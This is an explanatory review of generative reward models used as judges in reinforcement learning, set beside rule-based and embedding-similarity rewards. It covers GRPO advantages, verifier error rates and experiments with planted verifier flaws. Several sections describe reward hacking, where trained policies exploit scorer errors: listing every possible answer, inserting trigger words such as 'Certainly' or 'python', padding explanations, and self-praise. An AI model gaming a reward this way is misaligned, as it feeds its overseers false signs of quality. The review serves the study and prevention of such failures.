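# Generative reward models as judges: their reliability, their explanations, and how they compare with rule-based and embedding rewards

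## Three ways to score a model's output: rules, embedding similarity and a generative judge

A generative reward model is a language model that judges another language model's output in ordinary text, producing a score that developers use to train the other model. Researchers commonly call the grading model the judge and the model in training the policy. The term "generative reward model" dates from 2024, but the practice of asking one model to grade another is somewhat older. Two alternatives are fixed code that checks an answer against an answer key, and a numerical measure of how similar an output is to an example of a good answer.

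A wrong score does more damage in training than on a leaderboard, where it misplaces a finished system by a rank or two. During training, the policy comes to produce more of whatever scored well, including whatever scored well by mistake. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the reward as a stand-in for the true answer. Errors in that stand-in can matter a great deal or hardly at all.

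### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the scores they receive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the idea with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. It receives 1 point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and over many rounds its behaviour shifts towards heating the room when it is cold. The rule it uses to pick an action in each situation is called its policy.

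With a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole response. The response does not determine the next prompt, so one prompt and one response make a complete episode. Usually a single reward arrives at the end, and every token (a word or piece of a word) before the last one earns nothing by itself. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, roughly as follows:

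$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and moving the parameters along the gradient makes that response more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the response was than the policy's average response to the same prompt. Training makes the response more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

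Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate that average. An older method, PPO, trains a second large network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), a scorer gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

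$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the same $A_i$. Suppose a group has four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the rewards provide no training signal. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it normally penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

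Under this formula, only differences within a group count. Overrating every response by the same amount therefore has no effect, but misjudging one response shifts the advantages of all the others too. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare rewards. In a group of 64 where one response earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful response has an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1.0 for each successful response in a group where half succeed. This is useful if the response solved a hard problem, but harmful if the scorer made a mistake. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and uses the plain difference from the mean. Lambert notes that this weakens the signal from hard prompts where only one response in many succeeds.

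*OR Else* (2026), a paper on a different training objective, notes that the definition of "standard deviation" varies slightly between implementations. The figures in this section use the definition that divides by $G$ rather than $G-1$.

### A rule

A rule-based reward is the output of fixed code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the common form, with $a$ for the reference answer (the answer that the dataset treats as correct) and $o_i$ for the policy's output:

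$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o_i \text{ is equivalent to } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hard part is deciding whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. The scoring code first has to extract the answer from a response that may run to thousands of words, typically by looking for a box or phrase that the prompt specified. It then normalises the answer by removing differences that should not count, such as capital letters, stray spaces, the comma in "1,000" and perhaps the difference between 0.5 and ½. Then it compares the result with the normalised reference. If the answer is a computer program, the scoring code can run it against a set of tests instead.

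A rule-based reward takes very little compute and always gives the same output the same score. A programmer can also read the code to see why an answer failed. But somebody has to foresee every acceptable form of an answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that rules need problems with accessible answers, and that many rules give feedback only on the final result, not on which step went wrong. Rules work well for mathematics, code and logic puzzles, but not for most of what people ask language models to do.

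Rules can also label the training data for a learned scorer. In *DeepSeekMath*, a trained model provided the reward for GRPO, and a rule that checked the answer produced that model's training labels.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a language model represents a piece of text, arranged so that texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. An embedding reward measures how close the output's list lies to that of a reference answer. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows from a common origin:

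$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Arrows in the same direction score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

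One way to measure embedding similarity is to embed each text as a whole and take the cosine between the two vectors. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) instead compares texts token by token. It was designed to evaluate machine translation and image captions, where the standard metrics counted shared words and so gave paraphrases lower scores. With the reference "people like foreign cars", two of those metrics scored "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

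BERTScore embeds every token of the reference and of the candidate in its context, so the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. It then pairs each reference token with the most similar candidate token and averages these similarities, which gives a quantity called recall. Going the other way, from each candidate token to its best partner in the reference, gives precision. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between token $i$ of the reference, which has $m$ tokens, and token $j$ of the candidate, which has $n$. Then:

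$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\, s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The final score is usually $F$. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more than common ones. (These two quantities share their names with the precision and recall of a verifier, defined further on, and the two pairs measure different things.)

In practice the raw scores fall in a narrow range. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues compute a baseline $b$, the average score of random, unrelated sentence pairs, and rescale each score to $(F-b)/(1-b)$. This doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. The advantages depend only on the order of the scores within a group and the relative gaps between them.

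Some uses need a simple accept or reject decision. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), a study of how to grade answers to factual questions, uses BERTScore for this by accepting every answer that scores at or above a chosen threshold. This adds a source of error, because the threshold can be badly chosen.

### A generative judge

The scalar reward model is an older learned alternative to the generative judge. To build one, developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the score, and train it on labelled examples. A generative judge keeps the part that produces text. It receives a prompt, writes a rationale and gives a verdict, which is then converted into a reward.

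A widely copied prompt comes from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, and Lambert prints it in full. Under this prompt, the judge must impartially compare two assistants' answers to a user's question on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, without favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first. It must then write a short explanation and finish with A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets, so that a program can read the result.

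An example from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) shows what the rationale can add. The problem asks how much a man saves by replacing a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The solution being scored priced the bundle at $8 because it overlooked the word "each", and so gave the saving as $42. The bundle actually costs $16, so he saves $34. A scalar reward model gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999. The generative judge checked it step by step, found the error in the third step and gave it a score of 0.0015. This single example was hand-picked, so it shows how the mechanism can work but is little evidence of how often it does.

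#### From verdict to number

The simplest way to convert a judgement into a score is to parse its text. A program searches for the verdict and turns "yes" into 1 and "no" into 0, or reads a grade such as 7 out of 10. It needs a fallback for when it finds no verdict.

The other way ignores which word the judge finally writes and uses the probability of that word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. So one can ask "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and take the probability of "Yes" as the reward:

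$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, I)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution, $v$ the rationale the judge has written and $I$ the closing question. The judge can also skip the rationale, which removes $v$. Since a single rationale may contain an error, Zhang and colleagues sample 32 of them and average the resulting probabilities. On one geometry problem with a wrong solution, this average was 0.438, while the scalar model gave 0.827. The parsed verdict in the rationale they print is a firm "no", but the average shows that the call was close.

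*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. It uses the confidence of a judge that has a reference answer as the reward, arguing that a graded signal is steadier when answers are noisy or ambiguous. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can magnify small differences in confidence. If a judge gives four correct responses "Yes" probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98, parsed verdicts would produce equal rewards and no update, while the probabilities produce advantages of −1.41, 0, +1.41 and 0. Whether a difference of 0.01 carries information about quality depends on the judge. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantages would be −0.01, 0, +0.01 and 0.

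#### With or without a reference, one output or two

A reference-based judge is given a correct or good answer along with the output, and mostly has to decide whether the two agree. A reference-free judge is given only the prompt and the output, so it has to work out what a correct answer would be. These tasks require different skills. Recognising that "180 minutes" equals "3 hours" takes little knowledge, but checking a proof without an answer key can take as much as writing one. Liu and colleagues' formal definition of a reward model makes the reference answer an optional input, so a single judge can fill both roles with different prompts. Some judges are also given a list of criteria (a rubric), or write their own, before they give a verdict.

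A pointwise judge scores one output by itself. A pairwise judge reads two and picks the better, as in the MT-Bench prompt. GRPO needs one number per response, so pointwise scores fit directly, and pairwise verdicts need another step. Comparing every response in a group of 64 with every other would take 2,016 judgements for one prompt. A cheaper route is to compare each response with one fixed baseline response. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, show how to turn such a comparison into a reward. If the judge prefers response $y$ to the baseline with probability $p$, then under the standard statistical model of preferences (the Bradley–Terry model) the difference in reward between the two is

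$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.5 gives zero, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.1 gives about −2.2. A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first.

#### How developers make a judge

The quickest method is to prompt an existing model without further training, which is what people usually mean by "LLM-as-a-judge". Mahan and colleagues trace it to 2022 work in which a model chose between outputs according to a written set of principles, and to the 2023 MT-Bench study.

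The two 2024 papers argued for training the judge as well, and both called the result GenRM. *Generative Verifiers* used ordinary next-token prediction on solutions with known labels to train a judge to follow each solution with "Yes" or "No". A second version wrote a rationale first. Good rationales for training were hard to obtain. Keeping only those that reached the right verdict removed few bad ones, because a guess on a yes/no question is right half the time. The model that wrote the training rationales was therefore also given a correct solution, which made errors easier to point out. The finished judge did not need a correct solution. When a Gemma 2 9B judge picked the best of several Gemini 1.0 Pro solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. This experiment tested selection among finished answers and did not train a policy.

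Mahan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to judge which of two chat responses was better. It agreed with the labels of a held-out test set 52.25% of the time when prompted to answer at once, barely better than chance, and 67.75% when prompted to reason first, with a majority vote over 32 samples. Agreement was 67.4% after the model was trained on its own rationales that had reached the right verdict. It rose to 73.9%, level with scalar reward models trained on the same data, when the model was trained to prefer those rationales over ones that had reached the wrong verdict. The improvement seems to have come from the contrast with failed rationales, since training on the successful ones alone did not help.

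Many later judges are trained by reinforcement learning. The judge acts as a policy that writes a rationale and a verdict, and it receives a reward when the verdict matches a known label. Liu and colleagues list several judges from 2025 that were trained this way with GRPO. Their survey also notes that all generative judges respond more slowly than a scalar model because they have to write text for every output they score.

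The abbreviation "GRM" is used for two kinds of reward model, and results for one are not evidence about the other. It can stand for generative reward model, as in DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes principles and critiques. It also stands for "Generalizable Reward Model", the scalar reward model in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024). That model's training includes text generation to keep the network's internal representations from deteriorating, but its reward comes from a separate numerical output, not from a written rationale.

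### One question, four answers

Suppose the question is how long a journey takes, and the reference answer is "3 hours". The policy writes four answers: "3 hours", "180 minutes", "not 3 hours" and "30 hours". The first two are correct.

An exact-match rule accepts only the first. A sound judge given the reference should accept the first and also the second, because 180 minutes is 3 hours. It should reject the third because it negates the reference, and the fourth because it is ten times too long.

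The similarity scores below are invented for illustration, but the one for "not 3 hours" follows BERTScore's procedure, using made-up token similarities. In this example, "3" and "hours" each match their counterparts in the reference at 0.98, and the best match for "not" scores 0.80. Recall is 0.98 because every token in the reference has a close match. Precision is the average of 0.80, 0.98 and 0.98, which is 0.92. The combined score is 0.95, only 0.05 below a perfect score, even though "not" reverses the meaning.

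Each cell gives the reward and then, in brackets, the GRPO advantage when the four answers form a group.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Similarity (invented) | Sound judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | yes | 1 (+1.73) | 1.00 (+1.13) | 1 (+1.00) |
| 180 minutes | yes | 0 (−0.58) | 0.78 (−1.56) | 1 (+1.00) |
| not 3 hours | no | 0 (−0.58) | 0.95 (+0.52) | 0 (−1.00) |
| 30 hours | no | 0 (−0.58) | 0.90 (−0.09) | 0 (−1.00) |

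Exact match pushes the policy away from "180 minutes" as hard as from the two wrong answers. With these numbers, the similarity reward does worse, because it pushes the policy hardest away from a correct answer and slightly toward a wrong one. A better embedding model might order the four answers differently, and a better rule could convert units. The judge's column assumes a judge that makes no mistakes, and experiments are needed to show how close real judges come to that.

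A verifier is any rule or model that decides whether an output agrees with a reference. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct outputs that are accepted. Exact match has one false negative here and no false positives, so its precision is 1 and its recall is ½. Accepting every output with a similarity of 0.85 or more gives two false positives and one false negative, for a precision of ⅓ and a recall of ½. No other threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to accept "180 minutes", which scores 0.78, accepts every output.

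Rules can produce false positives too. A programmer who finds exact match too strict might accept any output that contains the string "3 hours". That rule accepts a full sentence such as "The journey takes 3 hours", but it also accepts "not 3 hours".

It has a worse flaw, which appears only in training. A policy that answers every question of this kind with a list, "1 hours, 2 hours, 3 hours" up to 24, earns full reward whenever the true answer is a whole number of hours within a day, even though the list tells the reader nothing. This is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through the scorer's errors rather than through better outputs. Yang and colleagues also call it over-optimisation, and describe it as training that seems to improve the score while the true quality falls. It can happen without anyone intending it. If the policy happens to write such a list once, GRPO gives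 the list a positive advantage whenever other answers in the group fail, and lists become more common.

The usual test of a scorer, static accuracy, would probably miss the problem. It measures the share of a fixed set of labelled outputs that the scorer gets right, with no training going on. On the four answers above, the "contains" rule gets two right and exact match gets three, but neither figure shows how the scorer handles lists, because the set has none. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that reward models with high accuracy on clean test examples can still fail when the text has typing errors or an unfamiliar format. Training constantly changes the policy's outputs and reinforces the changes that raise its score.

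## What calculation and deliberately planted errors show about learning from an imperfect judge

Every rule or judge makes some mistakes, and how much they harm the policy depends on what kind they are. A short calculation gives the harm from random mistakes. To test it, researchers take a task with answers they can check exactly, plant known errors in the reward, and track the policy's true performance while it trains on the faulty reward. The effects of random errors mostly match the calculation, but the calculation can be badly wrong when the policy can learn what triggers an error.

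### Errors that depend only on correctness

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, set out the derivation. Let $r^*$ be the reward an output deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the verifier gives. Write $f_+$ for the false-positive rate (as a share of wrong outputs) and $f_-$ for the false-negative rate (as a share of correct ones). If these rates apply equally to every output, a wrong output earns $f_+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-f_-$. One line covers both cases:

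$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = f_+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean. If a share $c$ of the group is correct, the expected mean is $f_+ + Jc$, so the expected advantage (before any division by the standard deviation) is

$$\mathbb{E}[A] = J\,(r^* - c)$$

The term $f_+$ cancels because every output receives it. A perfect verifier would give $r^*-c$, so random errors multiply the learning signal by $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index.

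When $J$ is above zero, training still favours correct outputs, only more slowly. At zero, the judge accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, so its rewards favour neither. Below zero, it accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones, and the policy learns to produce wrong outputs. High static accuracy does not guarantee a positive $J$. If 10% of outputs are correct, a judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, but its $J$ is zero.

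Suppose a group has 12 outputs, 2 of them correct, and the judge has a false-negative rate of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. Then $J$ is 0.7 and the expected mean reward is 0.217. Each correct output has an expected advantage of 0.8 − 0.217 = +0.583, and each wrong one has 0.1 − 0.217 = −0.117.

Now suppose the judge always accepts one particular wrong output and always rejects the other nine. It still accepts one wrong output in ten, so both error rates and $J$ are unchanged.

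| Output | Perfect judge | Random errors | One wrong output always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 correct outputs | +0.833 | +0.583 | +0.583 |
| The favoured wrong output | −0.167 | −0.117 | +0.783 |
| Each of the 9 other wrong outputs | −0.167 | −0.117 | −0.217 |

The favoured wrong output now has the highest advantage in the group. The average for all ten wrong outputs is still −0.117, so the problem does not show in the averages.

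Training then raises the false-positive rate, even though the judge itself does not change. Suppose the policy comes to write the favoured wrong output six times in 12, and the rest are two correct outputs and four other wrong ones. The judge now accepts six of the 10 wrong outputs, so its false-positive rate is 0.6 and $J$ has fallen to 0.2.

### How well the prediction holds for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend the calculation to the whole course of training. They follow $p$, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, through an idealised version of GRPO with very small steps:

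$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Only $J$ can change the sign of the right-hand side, so any positive $J$ eventually drives $p$ to zero. Noise then affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, and a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. With a penalty for drifting from a reference model, training instead settles at an intermediate accuracy that depends on $J$.

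To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They flipped unit test results at random and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with no drift penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
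| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction at the boundary the theory predicts. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the claim about the endpoint is less secure, and a developer with a fixed budget would have ended up with a worse model.

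The two rows with $J$ = 0.3 also differ, and false positives did more damage. This may be because GRPO divides by $\sigma(p)$, the variability of the rewards, which rises when many wrong outputs are accepted. If every problem had the starting accuracy of 12.8%, then by the formula the expected advantages of correct and wrong outputs would differ by 1.56 when all errors are false negatives, but by only 0.68 when all are false positives. The order reverses once most outputs are correct, so this is a reason to worry about false positives mainly on hard problems. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found a small difference in the same direction on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's average score under GRPO, over six benchmarks and three seeds, fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false negatives and to 46.8 with 10% false positives.

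Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's review fit the theory less well. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, random rewards, for which $J$ is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards helped Llama and OLMo2 models little or made them worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Possible explanations include GRPO's limit on update size, which may strengthen habits the model already has, and the presence of benchmark questions in the model's earlier training data. Either way, a higher score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that the reward was good.

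### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The table with the favoured wrong output violates the assumption behind $J$, because the judge's error there depends on what the output contains. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the prompt or output, such as a keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

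Egashira and colleagues directly compared the kinds of planted error on sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756", whose answers a program can check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with one error pattern at a time, then tested each model on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each. The figures are the share of correct attempts.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
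| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

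Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then kept improving at arithmetic.

The effect of systematic false positives depended on what the models wrote along with the trigger word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then did ordinary arithmetic. Once nearly every output contained the word, nearly every output earned a reward of 1, so the rewards no longer provided a training signal. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a program and then invented its output, so they were unlearning arithmetic even though they earned full reward.

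To measure this link, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that outputs containing it would get under a perfect verifier. They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger.

- Phrases that were common at the start and went with wrong answers caused collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial outputs and led the model to repeat its prompt endlessly, for a final true reward of 0.02.
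- Phrases that went with correct answers caused a plateau, even if they were rarer. "To the result" ended at 0.68 and "add the first" at 0.72.
- Rare phrases that went with wrong answers mostly died out before the policy could exploit them. "Let me verify" ended at 0.89, about the same as clean training.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse final models. A flaw's effect also depends on the policy being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" flaw did not affect it.

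When the verifier made the "python" error only half the time, a correct answer again had the higher expected reward, and training was only slightly slower than with a clean verifier. Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one on every second step. The pattern was the same across three seeds and with OLMo3-32B. However, the task was always arithmetic, and the researchers chose the triggers by hand.

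### A positive $J$ with falling correctness

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a sharper counterexample to the simple theory in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on the result of an automatic check. In their task, a model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that would pass the check and 40% wrong answers that would fail. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, averaged over five seeds.

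This checker never rejects a correct answer, so its $J$ cannot be negative. If the policy reproduced the fine-tuning mixture exactly, the false-positive rate would be 30/70 and $J$ would be about 0.57. The theory for random errors predicts steady improvement from that starting point. By the end of training, almost all of the policy's wrong answers were ones the checker accepted, and $J$ was about 0.006.

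Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when this happens in a simplified form of training with exact gradients. Wrong answers that pass contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are among accepted answers, so an early lead can reinforce itself. In a simulation, correctness rose when 10% of the answers accepted at the start were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were.

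They also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone. Suppose the same checker is used in two cases, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The checker returns the same rewards in both, so the outputs, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution, and no monitor limited to them can tell the cases apart. Information from outside the checker makes it possible to distinguish them. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers against the truth and used the results to correct the updates, the model ended at 95.2% correct.

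This theory assumes a fixed checker with no false negatives, and it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative training as the largest gap in the field.

### Biases planted in a generative judge

The verifiers so far were programs, but in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the reward from a generative judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against a written list of criteria. A second copy checked for one irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward if the feature was present. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on either general instructions or medical questions, which made eight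 combinations of feature and training data.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases. Exploitation began as early as step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in answers to general instructions. The policy exploited features sooner when they already tended to occur in good responses, apparently because ordinary training made them more common first. This agrees with the finding on three-word phrases, although it rests on six runs.

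Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. On a separate test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus for self-praise and 23.7 after training with one. The undoctored judge, which was used to measure true quality during training, presumably had biases of its own. Policies trained with ordinary judges also find flaws that nobody planted.

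### False positives that did little harm

Some systematic false positives give the policy nothing to learn. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied natural errors in MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, which some wrong programs pass every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems using either the original tests or a replacement set of about 105 per problem, with five seeds and 400 steps for each. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

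The weaker tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the stronger tests. On 292 held-out problems, the models trained on the stronger tests were only 0.20 points ahead, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests stayed flat throughout training. Untrained models already wrote many of the same wrong programs, so it seems the policy was rewarded for mistakes it already made and didn't learn to make more. This is probably because each gap in the tests affected only one problem, whereas a word such as "python" worked on every problem.

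The result is only partly reassuring. Training improved held-out MBPP scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points, so there was little learning for bad rewards to disrupt. A manual audit found that only 47.6% of the supposed false positives were actually wrong programs. Many of the others failed because the stronger tests had defects. In two other model families, with 1.3 and 1 billion parameters, errors were similarly concentrated on problems that a check before training had flagged.

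### Testing a verifier before training

If the error rate is a poor guide, it might be better to measure how often the verifier ranks a worse output above a better one, and whether it tends to score too high or too low. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested these measures in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where they could compute the quality of an explanation exactly. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, and the model must name the features that decided the outcome. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against an exact reward and against several faulty ones.

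Training on the exact reward raised the true score on held-out cases from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two seeds. One faulty reward checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize naming too many. The policy learned to pad its lists, in one case naming eight features when three mattered. The faulty reward rose to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Before training, this reward had ranked the worse of two explanations higher 20.8% of the time and had scored explanations too high on average. A reward that randomly misread 30% of the features ranked explanations wrongly more often, 30.8% of the time, but its random errors only weakened learning and gave the policy nothing to exploit.

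Another reward checked only whether the model had stated the right decision. Almost every output passed, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. Using a language model as judge did no measurable harm, but it only had to identify which features an explanation named, which leaves much less room for error than judging whole essays.

The pre-training test predicted which kind of failure each reward would cause. In all ten further runs, the policy did worse with the padding-prone reward than with the exact reward, by more than two standard errors in seven. The size of the gap varied between setups, and five preregistered attempts to explain the variation did not produce a formula that could predict it.

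## Tests against human labels when a reference answer is given

In those experiments the researchers chose the errors, so they knew the error rates. Measuring a working judge's error rates requires comparing its verdicts with labels from people who read the same answers. On ordinary questions with a reference answer, the better judges from 2024 and later match the human labels more than 90% of the time. They do worse on answers that other judges disagree about, and much worse without the reference answer.

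### VerifyBench

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on questions with reference answers, collected from 41 sources in general, logical and mathematical reasoning. The researchers sorted the questions by the form of the answer into numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple choice and free text, and left out proofs and open-ended questions. They drew 2,000 questions of each type and had 22 models answer each question once. A Llama model provisionally labeled the 176,000 answers as correct or wrong. For each question, the researchers kept two answers with each label. At least two people checked each of these answers, and a more senior annotator settled disagreements. The final set has 250 questions of each type, each with one correct and one wrong answer, for a total of 2,000 answers.

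The prompt instructs the judge to compare only the final results, to rely on the reference without checking it, and to ignore differences in units or notation. Half the answers are wrong, so guessing scores about 50%. The best judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, scored 95.9%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini from 2024 scored 92.9%. Math-verify, a widely used rule checker, scored 67.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, scored 61.0%. Because the set is balanced, $J = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, which gives 0.92 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.34 for math-verify.

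Math-verify's average combines very different results for different types of answer. It scored 85.6% on numbers and 75.6% on expressions, but 55.0% on multiple choice and 51.6% on free text, which is close to guessing. The last two scores are low mostly because math-verify is designed for mathematics. But even on numbers, it did worse than gpt-oss-120b, which scored 98.0%.

The judges' mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of answer. GPT-4o scored 94.8% on numbers overall but 87.1% on answers with several values, and 90.2% on expressions overall but 78.1% on equations. It also did worse on free text that had to match the reference in meaning (85.3%) than on free text that had to contain a particular word (93.3%). Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a list of values because its order differed from the reference, or an expression because it wasn't simplified. These subgroups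 are small. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 60 equations and 60 answers with several values.

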